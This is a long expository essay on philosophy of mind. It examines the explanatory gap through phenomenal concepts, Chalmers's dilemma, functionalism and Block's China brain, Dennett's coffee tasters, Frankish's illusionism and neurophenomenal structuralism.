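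Suppose a purely physical creature has a recognitional concept of a taste, one that includes no description of the taste's causes or effects. Physicists could explain heat because our concept of heat includes what heat does, and they found what does those things. The creature's concept includes nothing of this kind, so however much it learned about its own brain, it could never conclude by reasoning alone that a particular brain state was that taste. It would therefore face an explanatory gap even though its recognitional concept and its concept of the brain state referred to the same state.

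On some versions of this account, such as Michael Tye's, a phenomenal concept refers to the quality that normally triggers it when people attend to their experiences. In *Phenomenal Concepts*, Balog objects that a trigger and its effect are separate events, so someone could think "this pain" about a supposedly present pain while having no pain, which seems inconceivable. Like Chalmers and Yetter-Chappell, she prefers the idea that the thought contains the experience.

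In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), David Papineau gave a *quotational* account of how people think about experiences. A writer can refer to a word by putting the word itself in quotation marks. Similarly, on Papineau's account, people think of an experience with a mental phrase of the form "the experience: …" and fill the gap with the experience or an imagined copy of it. Balog compares the experience to the ink in which the concept is written.

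The account predicts the same failure of deduction, because an enclosed taste, like a recognised one, is not a description of causes and effects. It also predicts that physical descriptions will *seem* to leave the taste out. A neuroscientist can think about pattern R without tasting anything, and that thought will seem to lack something the eater's thought has. But a thought can be about something it doesn't contain, so the neuroscientist may still be thinking about the taste.

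Enclosure can't fully explain how a thought refers to an experience. Balog notes that the concept of an atom consists of atoms, but that isn't why it refers to them. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau raises another difficulty, which led him to revise his account. The thought "I am not having that experience now, or even imagining it" can be true, which would be impossible if every such thought had to contain the experience. He now models phenomenal concepts on the concepts we form of things we perceive. Someone who sees an unfamiliar bird stores a sensory pattern. Later sightings reactivate the pattern, and the person attaches new information to it. Balog limits enclosure to thoughts about what one is feeling now. She says people can think about a friend's taste of lemon without tasting lemon themselves, provided they could recognise the taste if they experienced it.

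Other physicalists compare phenomenal concepts with words such as "now". A complete history of the world would not tell its reader what time it is now, yet nobody concludes that the present moment is nonphysical. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers, 2006) gives a good reason to doubt the comparison. If I have forgotten who I am, other people who know all the objective facts can't share my ignorance, but they can still be ignorant of what my peach tastes like to me.

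### Does an identity need explaining?

Papineau thinks philosophers have exaggerated the importance of failures of deduction. His example in *Reply to Kirk and Melnyk* (2003) is the claim that Tully had brown hair. A complete physical history might record the hair colour of every human being who ever lived, but someone who knew Tully only by name still couldn't deduce which of these people he was. Papineau writes that explanatory gaps of this sort are "two-a-penny", and this one gives no reason to think that Tully was a spirit.

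People who learn that Cicero was Tully don't usually ask why he was. There was only one man, and he couldn't have failed to be himself. On this way of thinking, a true identity needs no explanation. We can ask how anyone knows it is true, or why one thing has two names. Similarly, we can ask for evidence that the taste is pattern R, and for an account of our two concepts of it. But if the taste is R, it makes no sense to ask how R *produces* the taste, since nothing produces itself.

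Robert Kirk, himself a physicalist, objects that such an identity would be *brute*, meaning that nobody could deduce it from the physical facts, and therefore mysterious. We can easily understand how a man gets a name, but not how a phenomenal concept comes to apply to a physical property. Papineau concedes that phenomenal concepts may be harder to understand than names, but replies that a detailed account of how they work should remove the mystery, even if his own account has flaws.

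This is a reasonable reply to Kirk, but it doesn't deal with Levine's aliens. Historians can establish that Cicero and Tully were one man by following a single life through the records. But the evidence that connects human pain with C-fibres is equally good evidence for connecting it with a broader state that hydraulic aliens share. A physicalist who says that identities need no explanation still has to say which identity to accept, and Levine's point was that we could have used an explanation to decide.

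Papineau also asks why the identity of mind and brain goes on seeming strange to people when Cicero's identity with Tully doesn't. He thinks people don't fully believe that mind and brain are identical. *Is the Mystery an Illusion?* quotes his earlier remark that "something stops us really believing" it, and he includes people who call themselves materialists. They ask why brain states should be *accompanied* by feelings, which assumes that the two are distinct. Papineau compares them with people who cross their fingers as their plane takes off. He traces the disbelief to what he calls the *antipathetic fallacy*, in which people notice that thoughts about grey matter don't involve feelings and mistakenly conclude that such thoughts aren't *about* feelings. Andrew Melnyk suggests instead that our minds can't merge the two files of information the way they do when we learn that two names belong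 to one person.

When Papineau presented this diagnosis to colleagues, the philosopher Scott Sturgeon called it an interesting sociological hypothesis. Papineau came to agree that the claim was empirical and allowed that different explanations might apply to different people. The diagnosis needs evidence from psychology, especially since dualists have a simpler explanation, which is that the taste and the brain state seem distinct because they are distinct.

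### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers considers the appeal to phenomenal concepts perhaps the most attractive option for a physicalist, and argues that it can't work in any version. Its defenders pick out some feature of the way we think about our experiences, such as having concepts that enclose them. This feature must explain our peculiar knowledge of experience, and the physical facts must explain why we have the feature. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person that lacks it:

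1. If we can, then the physical facts don't explain why people have the feature, and there is a new gap where the old one was.
2. If we can't, then zombies have the feature too. But zombies don't share our knowledge of what experiences are like, so the feature doesn't explain that knowledge.

The argument doesn't assume that zombies are possible. It needs only the claim that they are conceivable, which the physicalists in question accept.

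To show that zombies would know less than we do, Chalmers imagines two of them arguing. One claims that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond anything functional, and the other denies it. Chalmers and these physicalists agree that a person who makes this claim in our world is right. In the zombies' world, the one who denies it seems to be right. If so, the zombie who makes the claim is mistaken, even though the same words express knowledge when we say them.

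Chalmers then tests the quotational account by imagining an engineer who builds a system that encloses one of its neural states in a thought of the form "that state: …". The engineer replaces the state with another that plays the same role but has a different inner nature. There is no reason to expect this to change what the system knows, since in either case it can think only "I am in this state now". Chalmers calls such an account *thin*, because it is easy to explain physically but doesn't give the system the knowledge that a person gains from tasting a peach. If the engineer had enclosed a taste instead, the system might have such knowledge, but this *thick* kind of account takes the experience for granted. Chalmers classes Loar's account as thick and Papineau's as thin.

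Papineau accepts the dilemma. According to Chalmers, Papineau holds that a silicon copy of a person, even without consciousness, would refer to its own inner states and know about them in much the way we know about ours. If so, zombies would share our situation, and a thin account may explain it. Chalmers replies that this credits zombies with too much, because when we conceive of a zombie, we conceive of someone with no inner life to know about, rather than someone who knows a different sort of inner life just as well.

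In an earlier example that supports Papineau's side, Balog imagined people called Yogis who can directly recognise some of their own brain states even though those states feel like nothing. She suggested that zombies might do the same. Chalmers thinks a Yogi who entered a new state would learn only the trivial fact that this sort of state is this sort of state. A person who tastes a peach for the first time seems to learn more than that.

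*In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) argues that the dilemma adds no reason for rejecting physicalism beyond those in the original arguments. On Balog's account, the eater grasps directly what the taste is like because the taste is literally present in the eater's thought. The taste could be present in this way even if it is a brain state, since a brain state can be present in a thought too. Levine objects that physical presence doesn't explain presence to the mind. This is the weak point in Balog's reply, since the brain state that realises a thought presumably contains many things the thinker is unaware of, such as potassium ions.

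Balog doesn't claim to have refuted dualism. A dualist can accept the same account of the concepts and hold that the taste enclosed in the concept is nonphysical, as Chalmers does. She concludes that pure reasoning doesn't force either side to give way. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and a Master Argument* similarly concludes that the wider debate is a stalemate, though it finds the replies by Balog, Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet successful.

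A physicalist could also accept the new gap and consider it as harmless as the old one. Chalmers thinks this is the most reasonable response, but he correctly points out that phenomenal concepts then do nothing to support physicalism. Few people, though, become physicalists because of a theory of concepts. As Levine says, the main case for physicalism is causal and rests on dualists' trouble explaining how a taste could affect what people do. Someone persuaded by that case may reasonably use phenomenal concepts just to make sense of the gap.

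### What happens when you stub your toe

In *Closing the Gap on Pain*, Polger and Sufka (2004) try to make progress with mechanisms by describing an experience and the nervous system in equal detail and seeing whether the two descriptions fit. They don't expect any single match to persuade anyone. Chemists can say gold is the element with atomic number 79 because they have a general theory of atoms, and Polger and Sufka think a good enough theory of the nervous system would justify identifying pains with neural processes in the same way.

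| What a person feels | What Polger and Sufka match it with |
|---|---|
| Pain from crushing, burning or stinging | Receptors that respond to pressure, heat or chemicals |
| How strong the pain is | Receptor responses and activity in the nerve fibres |
| A sharp pain, then a dull one | Faster Aδ fibres and slower C-fibres |
| Where it hurts | Maps of the body's surface in the somatosensory cortex |
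| How unpleasant it is | Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex |

Several experiments suggest that the strength of a pain and its unpleasantness depend on different parts of the brain. In one experiment that Polger and Sufka describe, people held a hand in hot water while hypnotic suggestion changed how unpleasant the pain was without changing how strong it felt. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, rose with the unpleasantness. In a similar study, the suggestions changed the pain's strength instead, and the largest change in activity was in the somatosensory cortex, which maps the body.

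They also describe a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the part of this map that represents his left hand. A laser pulse on his left foot caused a pain he could locate well. A pulse three times as intense on his left hand caused no pain sensation, but he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and wanted to avoid it. He couldn't say what kind of sensation it was or how strong. So although pain seems simple to the person who has it, its unpleasantness can occur without the pain sensation.

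The best example for Polger and Sufka's view is a stubbed toe, which hurts sharply at first and then throbs dully. The Aδ fibres are thicker than the C-fibres and have an insulating sheath, so their signals arrive sooner. This lets us see why one pain follows the other, much as we can see why water boils. But it doesn't explain why the fast fibres give rise to a sharp pain and the slow ones to a dull pain. The signals could travel at the same speeds even if the dull pain came first.

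Polger and Sufka would answer that a true identity leaves nothing further to explain, and they say that believers in the explanatory gap typically agree. Levine disagreed, arguing that "pain is the firing of C-fibres" would leave something unexplained even if it were true. Matching feelings with mechanisms can give us good reason to believe an identity without making the identity intelligible.

Some defenders of this view admit that neuroscientists have no general theory comparable to atomic theory, but argue that we are already justified in identifying sensations with brain processes. They suppose that chemists could have known that uranium had an atomic number before finding out what it was. The comparison would be more convincing if someone had already explained why even one experience feels the way it does, as chemists had explained the properties of other elements.

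Research of this kind helps with Levine's worry about choosing between identities. If the unpleasantness of pain varies with activity in the cingulate cortex while the pain's strength stays the same, nobody should identify all of pain with C-fibre firing. More experiments could rule out other candidates in humans, but we could not learn from them whether a creature with valves instead of nerves feels anything when it stubs its toe.

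## The view that function is all there is

A functionalist thinks we can find out whether a creature with valves instead of nerves feels anything by checking whether its valves do what our nerves do. On this view, if stubbing a toe puts the creature into a state that does everything pain does in us, it is in pain, and there is nothing more to discover about its pain.

Functionalism grew out of behaviourism, whose supporters identified mental states with tendencies to act. Critics pointed out that a desire alone doesn't determine any particular action. Someone who wants another peach will reach into the bowl only if they believe there is one left in it. Functionalists therefore define a mental state partly by its effects on other mental states. This looks circular, because the taste of a peach and the craving for more each help to define the other. The American philosopher David Lewis avoided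 the circularity by using a technique from the logician Frank Ramsey.

### Defining a taste by what it does

A vending machine illustrates the basic idea. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, describes one that sells Coke for ten cents, takes nickels and dimes, and has two internal states:

| | In State 1 | In State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inserts a nickel | Gives nothing, goes to State 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to State 1 |
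| Someone inserts a dime | Gives a Coke, stays in State 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to State 1 |

The table contains everything that makes a state State 2. State 2 could be the position of a lever or a charge in a circuit, as long as it has the right connections to the coins, the Cokes and State 1. Nobody thinks the machine in State 2 *wants* a nickel, but functionalists claim that a vastly longer table of the same kind would contain everything that makes a person's mental states what they are.

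Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, compared words for mental states with the names in a detective story. A detective tells everyone in the drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they can follow the story because it tells them what each one did. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

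On Lewis's view, "pain" and "craving" work as if some forgotten genius had introduced them as names for states that play certain roles in a story. The story consists of platitudes everyone knows about how mental states are connected with each other, with what happens to people and with what people do. Lewis admitted that no such genius existed, but thought the words mean what they would have meant if one had.

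Here is a toy theory of the taste of a peach:

> A ripe peach in the mouth causes peach-taste. Peach-taste causes craving and makes the eater say "that's a good one". Craving makes the eater take another bite.

It contains two mental terms, "peach-taste" and "craving". We understand the rest without any psychology. The next step is to replace the two mental terms with variables and say that something fits the description:

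> There are two states, P and Q, such that a ripe peach in the mouth causes P, P causes Q and makes the eater say "that's a good one", and Q makes the eater take another bite.

Logicians call this the *Ramsey sentence* of the theory. If T stands for the whole theory, we have gone from T(peach-taste, craving) to ∃P ∃Q T(P, Q), where ∃ means "there is". We can now read off a definition:

> x has peach-taste if and only if ∃P ∃Q [T(P, Q) and x is in P].

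The right-hand side contains no mental terms, so the definition is no longer circular. The same sentence defines craving if we put "x is in Q" at the end. A serious theory would add the taste's many other effects, such as memories and judgments of similarity. Lewis required only that some set of states come close enough to fitting the platitudes, so some of them could be false.

Now suppose physiologists discover that pattern R, the brain activity that a ripe peach causes, does what P does in the theory. The rest is deduction:

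1. Peach-taste is whatever state plays this role.
2. Pattern R plays this role.
3. So peach-taste is pattern R.

Papineau thought that physicalists could accept such an identity without being able to deduce it. Lewis thought that once physiologists had established the second premise, we would have to accept the identity because of what our words mean. If Lewis is right, the explanatory gap closes, and the taste is no more mysterious than heat. But Levine argued that our idea of an experience includes how it feels as well as what it does, so he would reject the first premise, and the deduction can't settle that disagreement.

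On this account, a creature with valves could also taste peaches, but the taste would be some state of its valves. *What is Functionalism?* (Block, 1996) compares Lewis's use of such words to the phrase "the winning number", which might pick out 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. Other functionalists identify the taste with the role itself, that is, with being in some state or other that does these things. On both views, all creatures that taste peaches have a state that plays this role, and a mechanistic description adds only what that state is in each of them.

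The choice of starting theory matters a good deal. Lewis used common sense, but a functionalist could instead use a finished scientific psychology, which would include details ordinary people don't know. Too much detail causes trouble, though. If one person says "that's a good one" and another says "delicious", a definition that includes the exact words puts them in different states. Every state defined by its connection with the taste then differs too, until the two people have almost no mental states in common. So a functionalist needs a principled way to ignore some differences in what people do, and Block doubts that a method that worked for pain, say, would also work for beliefs.

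### Could a nation taste a peach?

A machine with a sugar sensor, a recorded voice and a motorised jaw could satisfy the toy definition, and presumably it would taste nothing. Functionalists answer that we need a better theory. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argues that a system might satisfy even a complete functional theory and still experience nothing.

He imagines a body that looks like yours from outside but has a hollow head full of little men. Signals from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head, and buttons there operate the muscles. A card on the wall shows a letter for the current state. One man's job is to wait until the card shows G and light 17 comes on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. The others have equally simple jobs, and together they carry out the complete table that describes you.

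In a second version, Block replaces the little men with the billion people of China. Each person has a two-way radio, satellites display the letter where everyone can see it, and for an hour the nation controls an artificial body. If someone puts a ripe peach in the body's mouth, it says "that's a good one" and takes another bite. It is doubtful that anything in this system tastes the peach, even though the nation is in the state that functionalists say is the taste.

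Block answers several objections to the set-up. He argues that it doesn't matter if the system runs for only an hour, because its functional organisation includes what it *would* have done if it had received other signals. It also doesn't matter if the nation is slow, because we might meet intelligent beings who looked almost motionless until we watched them on time-lapse film.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, had tried to exclude such cases in advance. He stipulated that nothing capable of pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation that pain requires, in order to rule out things like swarms of bees. Block replies by imagining a distant region whose inhabitants, far smaller than our elementary particles, build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so that the ships behave exactly like ordinary matter. You settle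 there, eat the local food, and within a few years your body consists mostly of spaceships. Your neurons work just as before, and it is hard to believe that you would stop tasting your meals. So having people as parts can't be what makes the nation's case doubtful. Block suggests that the difference lies in how the people contribute, since in the spaceship case they leave your psychology and your neurons as they were.

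Some functionalists accept that the nation would have experiences. According to Tye's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Lycan thinks we doubt this because we are so small compared with the system. A creature the size of a neuron, trapped inside a human head, might be just as sure that nothing there was conscious. Block agrees that a brain doesn't look like a promising place for experiences, but points out that each of us knows from our own case that brains can have them. We don't know this about the nation, and the nation's praise for the peach isn't good evidence, because we know that its designers built it to copy us.

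Sydney Shoemaker argued that a complete functional duplicate of a person would have all the person's beliefs, including the belief that it was having experiences, and that something with such beliefs could hardly lack experiences. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks a zombie could have the same belief, or something close to it. Tye notes that even if the argument works, it shows only that function determines whether a creature has experiences, not which ones it has.

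Lycan also replies that the theory could include much of human physiology, which would exclude the nation. Block objects that this would also exclude intelligent Martians with a different physiology. He calls a theory that grants minds to too many things *liberal* and one that denies them to too many *chauvinist*, and argues that functionalists can avoid one fault only by committing the other. The case against the nation having a mind rests on intuition, and Block says that we should give up intuitions when a well-supported theory contradicts them, as people did with the feeling that the earth stands still. His example shows that functionalists need independent evidence for their view.

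### Taste as information about the fruit

Functionalists also have to say which of a taste's many causes and effects make it the taste it is. *Representationalists* focus on the information the taste carries. They hold that the taste of a peach is what the experience represents the peach as being like.

Michael Tye, among others, supports this view with an observation about attention. If you look at a patch of red paint on a white wall and then shift your attention to your experience of it, according to Tye, you find no new quality, just the same red, which still seems to be on the wall. This would hold even if you were hallucinating and the wall were bare. Similarly, if you try to attend to the tasting of a peach rather than to the fruit, you find sweetness, sourness and aroma, which seem to belong to what is in your mouth. On Tye's account, the taste is part of the *content* of the experience.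 An experience has its taste as a word has its meaning, which isn't a quality of the word in the way that its length is.

The relevant kind of content doesn't depend on recognition. A telescope looks much the same whether or not the viewer knows what it is, and a peach could taste the same to a fruit grower as to someone who has never heard of peaches. The content must also be *poised*, meaning ready to directly affect what the creature believes and wants. A Venus flytrap would keep snapping at flies even if they began to make it ill. It has no beliefs or desires for the content to affect, so Tye concludes that it experiences nothing. Likewise, a signal about sugar wouldn't be a taste if it only adjusted the flow of a person's saliva and could never influence a decision to take another bite.

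Many representationalists add that what a state represents depends partly on what it is connected to in the outside world. If so, a complete description of the eater's brain would leave out something relevant to the experience, the brain's connection with peaches. On one version of this view, a sensory state represents whatever it evolved to detect. Suppose lightning struck a log in a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of a living person. On this version, the copy's states would represent nothing because it has no evolutionary history, so it could eat a peach without tasting it. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe, and other versions of the view avoid it.

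Chalmers's objection to explaining a taste through representation applies here, and introspection can't settle the matter. Block argues that even if we notice only the qualities of the fruit, we know by introspection what the experience is like, but we need a theory to determine whether what it is like consists in what the experience represents.

### The coffee tasters

These objections assume that the taste itself exists, separate from everything it leads people to do and think. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, argued that nobody has a clear idea of what this would be. The title comes from a joke dictionary in which "to quine" is to deny resolutely the existence of something real or significant. Dennett's target was qualia in his narrow sense, which are supposed to be directly known to their owner, impossible to put into words, private, and *intrinsic*, meaning that they don't consist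 in relations to anything else.

His main example is two men whose job is to keep Maxwell House coffee tasting the same from year to year. Mr Chase loved the coffee when he started six years ago but no longer likes it. He says that it tastes just as it always did, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Mr Sanborn has also stopped liking it, but he says that his standards haven't changed. He thinks something must have gone wrong with his taste buds, because the coffee no longer tastes to him the way it used to.

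Each of them could be mistaken. The taste may have changed so slowly that Chase didn't notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standards may have risen and distorted his memory of the old taste, much as a classroom desk looks surprisingly small to an adult who returns to it. Or the taste and the standards may both have changed a little for each man.

Dennett agrees that tests could help. If Chase can't recognise a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after his first sip, we shouldn't trust what he says about six years ago. Physiologists might find damage in the early stages of Sanborn's taste system, which would support his story. But everything a taster says or does depends on both how the coffee tastes to him and how he reacts to that taste, and a test of his behaviour measures only the combined result. If Chase now takes longer to give his verdict, he may be adjusting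 to a changed taste or applying more demanding standards. Looking inward doesn't help him either, because his private verdict is also a combined result. He can be confident that he used to like the coffee and now doesn't, but he is guessing when he says whether the taste or his reaction to it changed.

It might seem that a complete physiology would decide the question. Dennett imagines that a surgeon rewires Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. Over time Chase adapts. He calls sugar sweet again and no longer wants gravy on his ice cream. Physiologists trace the adaptation to the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. There are still two ways to describe what happened:

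- Sugar still tastes abnormal to Chase, but his memories have changed to match, so he notices nothing wrong.
- The comparison takes place before the taste arises, so sugar tastes sweet to him again.

The same physiological facts fit both descriptions, because none of them shows where the taste occurs in the process that runs from the tongue to speech. Chase can't tell which description is right, since things would seem the same to him in both cases.

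All this assumes that a taste is separate from a person's reaction to it. Chase's wife tells him this is silly, because disliking the coffee changes the experience. Similarly, people call beer an acquired taste, but an experienced drinker might say they would never have kept drinking it if it had kept tasting as it did at the first sip. If Chase's wife and the beer drinker are right, a taste depends partly on the drinker's reaction to it, so it isn't intrinsic.

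If Chase separates the taste from his reactions, he has no special authority about whether it has changed, but if he includes them, the taste depends partly on how he relates to it. Dennett thinks our ordinary idea of a taste doesn't settle whether it includes our reactions. He imagines taking a pill that makes him like cauliflower and being unable to say whether the pill changed the taste or only his attitude to it. He concludes that "there simply are no qualia at all", though he doesn't deny that people have conscious experiences or that these have properties. The properties he accepts are relational, such as the power of an inner state to make Chase feel that he has tasted something before.

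The natural reply is that there must be a fact about how the coffee tastes to Chase, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett compares this with experiments in which people wore glasses that turned their view upside down. After several days they moved around remarkably well. We could ask whether their view had turned the right way up again or the rest of the mind had turned over to match it, but it is far from clear that this question needs an answer. The comparison is less persuasive for sweetness than for up and down, which have a great deal to do with how people reach and move.

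Some evidence also suggests that a sensation can stay the same while a person's reaction to it changes. Block mentions lobotomy patients who say that their pains feel the same as before but no longer bother them. Dennett could answer that these patients are in Chase's position, and that their reports don't show which part of the experience has stayed constant. The brain measurements from the hypnosis experiments support a division between a pain's strength and its unpleasantness. But both affect what the pain is like, so this division falls well short of isolating an intrinsic quality separate from every reaction.

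Dennett's argument works better against someone who claims to know, just by tasting, that a pure quality has stayed the same for six years than against someone who says only that the coffee tastes some way to Chase this morning. Dennett replies that this second claim is empty if nothing follows from it about whether Chase or Sanborn is right. He borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who says he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it.

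### Is the taste an illusion?

Someone could accept everything Dennett says about the tasters and conclude only that tastes are less private and less intrinsic than people thought. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, calls this *weak* illusionism and defends a *strong* version, on which experiences have no phenomenal character, physical or nonphysical. A functional description of eating a peach would then leave nothing out, because the quality it supposedly omits doesn't exist.

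Frankish compares theories of experience to ways of responding to a man who seems to move objects by thought alone. We could accept that he does it and revise physics, accept it and explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Dualists take the first approach to the taste of a peach, most physicalists take the second, and illusionists take the third. Illusionists say that the eater's brain is in a complicated physical state, which the eater's introspection misrepresents as having a simple quality.

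Dennett's *Qualia Disqualified* describes a robot that compares colors by number. Asked whether the red of Santa Claus's suit is deeper than the red of the American flag, the robot looks up the flag's red in its memory as 163, measures the suit's as 172, and takes the difference of 9 to mean that Santa's red is somewhat deeper. Dennett says that a person who compares two remembered reds does nothing different in kind, though the human system is vastly more complex. He denies that either the robot or the person has qualia, but readily agrees that people *seem* to have them.

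Illusionists can still talk about the taste of peaches, just as someone leaving *King Lear* can say something worthwhile by calling Lear's anguish heart-breaking, though there was no anguish on the stage. Illusionists can also answer Block by saying that a nation that reproduced all our functions would be under the same illusion as we are, and would lack nothing that we have.

Many dualists accept that physical processes fully explain what people say about their experiences, and one argument for illusionism starts from this claim. If we could fully explain why people report UFOs without mentioning any UFOs, we would have good reason to stop believing in them. Frankish thinks the same goes for nonphysical tastes. The argument doesn't affect physicalists who say that the taste is pattern R, since R helps cause the reports. Frankish asks them what is left of the taste once they have agreed that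 it isn't private, intrinsic or ineffable. If all that is left is a brain state that people misrepresent when they introspect, these physicalists are illusionists without admitting it. He allows that physicalists can resist illusionism if they accept an explanatory gap, but adds that others may prefer to treat the taste as an illusion that can be explained.

Many people think illusionism refutes itself. A straight stick can look bent, but if a peach seems to you to taste sweet, then surely you are having a sweet taste. As the philosopher John Searle put it, where consciousness is concerned, the appearance is the reality. Beghetto's *The Realist Dilemma* calls this thesis "No-Gap" and argues that illusionism is harder to refute than most of its opponents suppose. Frankish answers the objection by distinguishing two meanings of "seeming". If seeming to have a sweet taste means having an experience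 that feels sweet, then there is no difference between seeming and tasting. But illusionists mean that a person *represents* themselves as having such an experience, and a representation can be false. Opponents will say that representing a taste is very different from having one. Frankish replies that whether we do anything more than represent it is the point in dispute. He is right that the objection assumes what it needs to prove, but his reply gives no reason to think the taste is missing.

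Illusionists' main task, which is harder than it may sound, is to explain why the illusion is so strong. Frankish calls this the *illusion problem* and proposes that it replace Chalmers's hard problem. People who measure the two lines in a familiar visual illusion accept that they are equal, even though one still looks longer. But very few people with toothache can accept that nothing about their state really feels like anything. Tye writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that strong illusionism is hard to take seriously and needs a theory of introspection to explain why it seems so absurd. He credits François Kammerer with proposing one in 2021.

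Frankish sketches several possible explanations of the illusion. Introspection may give people only partial access to their sensory states, so complicated states seem simple. Similarly, a child at the cinema takes cartoon animals to be real partly because the eye doesn't register the separate frames. Leibniz said something similar about colours and smells, though he never concluded that the qualities were unreal. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that natural selection favoured the illusion because creatures that seem to themselves to have a magical inner life take more interest in staying alive. Frankish also suggests that people can recognise their sensory states but have a mistaken theory of what they are, like a believer at a séance who points and says "that kind of ectoplasm".

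These remain proposals, and Closer to Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, which covers his work up to 2025, still describes illusionism as a broad framework that people can develop in many ways. It also stresses that Frankish accepts that conscious experiences are real and denies only the mysterious qualities that philosophers attribute to them.

Illusionists also face a new version of Levine's question about patterns R and U. They have to explain why R leads people to represent themselves as having the taste of a ripe peach, and U that of an unripe one, when neither taste exists. Frankish hopes to explain this by the roles these representations play in a person's thoughts, associations and behaviour. That at least makes it a question about function, but he admits that answering it will be a major challenge.

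## The view that quality is structure

Structuralists think the character of a peach's taste is a matter of structure, either among different tastes or within the single experience of tasting the peach. Like functionalists, they deny that the taste is a simple quality, independent of everything else. But they don't define it by what it makes people do, and most of them don't think it is an illusion. If they are right, truths about what an experience is like are truths about structure, and the premise that Chalmers's argument from structure and dynamics most depends on is false.

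### From judgments to a map

Psychologists mapped qualities long before philosophers built a theory on these maps. In such a map, called a *quality space*, each quality is a point, and the distance between two points reflects how different the qualities seem.

Some of the data come from tasks in which people try to tell two things apart. For example, people can just about tell 50 grams from 51, and 100 grams from 102, so the smallest difference in weight they notice is about 2% (Lyre, 2022, *Neurophenomenal structuralism*). The number of such steps between two qualities measures how far apart they are. In other tasks, people judge similarity directly. A typical question is whether purple or orange looks more like blue (Paßler and Doerig, 2024, *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*).

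Suppose someone rates how different four reds look, from 0 for identical to 10 for as different as two colours can be. I have invented these numbers to keep the arithmetic simple:

| | Scarlet | Crimson | Maroon | Brick red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Crimson | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Maroon | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Brick red | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

To draw the map, put scarlet at the point (0, 0) on a sheet of graph paper and crimson 3 units to its right, at (3, 0). Maroon goes at some point (x, y) that is 5 units from scarlet and 4 from crimson. By Pythagoras's theorem:

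> x² + y² = 25
>
> (x − 3)² + y² = 16

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 6x − 9 = 9, so x is 3 and y is either 4 or −4. The two solutions are mirror images with the same distances, so we can choose (3, 4). Brick red then fits only at (0, 4), and the four reds form a rectangle. They couldn't all lie on one line, because the distance from scarlet to maroon would then have to be 7 or 1.

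We have to look at the colours to find out what the two directions mean, because we can't work it out from the arithmetic. Here the reds on the right are bluer and those at the top are darker.

With real ratings of dozens of colours, no arrangement matches every judgment, so researchers use multidimensional scaling, which finds the arrangement that comes closest in a given number of dimensions. For colour as a whole they need three, usually hue, saturation and lightness. The hues form a ring, although wavelengths form a line from red to violet. Purple closes the ring, and no single wavelength looks purple, so a map of colours isn't just a map of wavelengths. The colour map is also lopsided, partly because blues can look darker than yellows.

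Taste and smell are harder to map. In 1916 the German psychologist Hans Henning arranged tastes in a tetrahedron, and smells in a prism with six primary smells at its corners. According to Paßler and Doerig, he and two collaborators came up with these six during a walk through a botanical garden, and a critic complained in 1927 that no proper statistics supported them. Researchers have since developed much better methods but still disagree about how many dimensions smell has, so there is no agreed map on which to locate the smell of a ripe peach.

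### A quality as a place among others

These maps are useful whatever qualities turn out to be. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* (Kob, 2023) defends the structuralist method separately from structuralist philosophy, with the philosophy's sceptics in mind. Relational structuralists go further and say that a quality is nothing more than its place on the map.

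The American philosopher Austen Clark thought the best available definition of orange would be something like a reddish yellow, as similar to red as to yellow, and more similar to either than to turquoise. Red and yellow would also be defined by their similarities to other colours, and none of the definitions would mention how a colour looks in itself. Clark concluded that such qualities seem intrinsic but are not. David Rosenthal similarly holds that the qualities of a creature's mental states depend on the differences it can discriminate.

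Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, connected this idea with the brain and called the result *neurophenomenal structuralism*. Lyre's version has two theses:

- An experience's place in a structure of similarities and differences fully determines which experience it is.
- A structure in the brain mirrors that structure.

*How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* (2024) applies the first thesis to a specific shade of red: the experience is what it is because it differs, to various degrees, from every other experience of colour. Lyre uses "mirroring" to mean that we can match brain states with qualities in a way that preserves the relations among them. If the brain state for scarlet is closer to the one for crimson than to the one for turquoise, scarlet looks more like crimson. Several brain states may match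 a single quality, since brains can do the same job with different wiring.

Even if both theses are true, a state's place on the map doesn't fully account for the experience. Lyre says that the place determines only *which* quality a conscious state has, and that some general mechanism, which he leaves to other theories, must also make the state conscious. A machine that sorted paint samples might have states arranged exactly like our colours, and we couldn't tell from his view alone whether it saw any colours.

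Lyre admits he has no proof that qualities are relational, but he thinks this is more plausible than the alternative. People can distinguish millions of colours, but as Papineau has pointed out, they do it by comparison and can't identify each shade on its own. If you chill one hand, warm the other and put both in lukewarm water, the water feels warm to the cold hand and cool to the warm one. Both sensations may be accurate, since each registers the difference between the hand and the water. Lyre also asks how anyone who thinks colours are intrinsic and unrelated could explain why some are alike.

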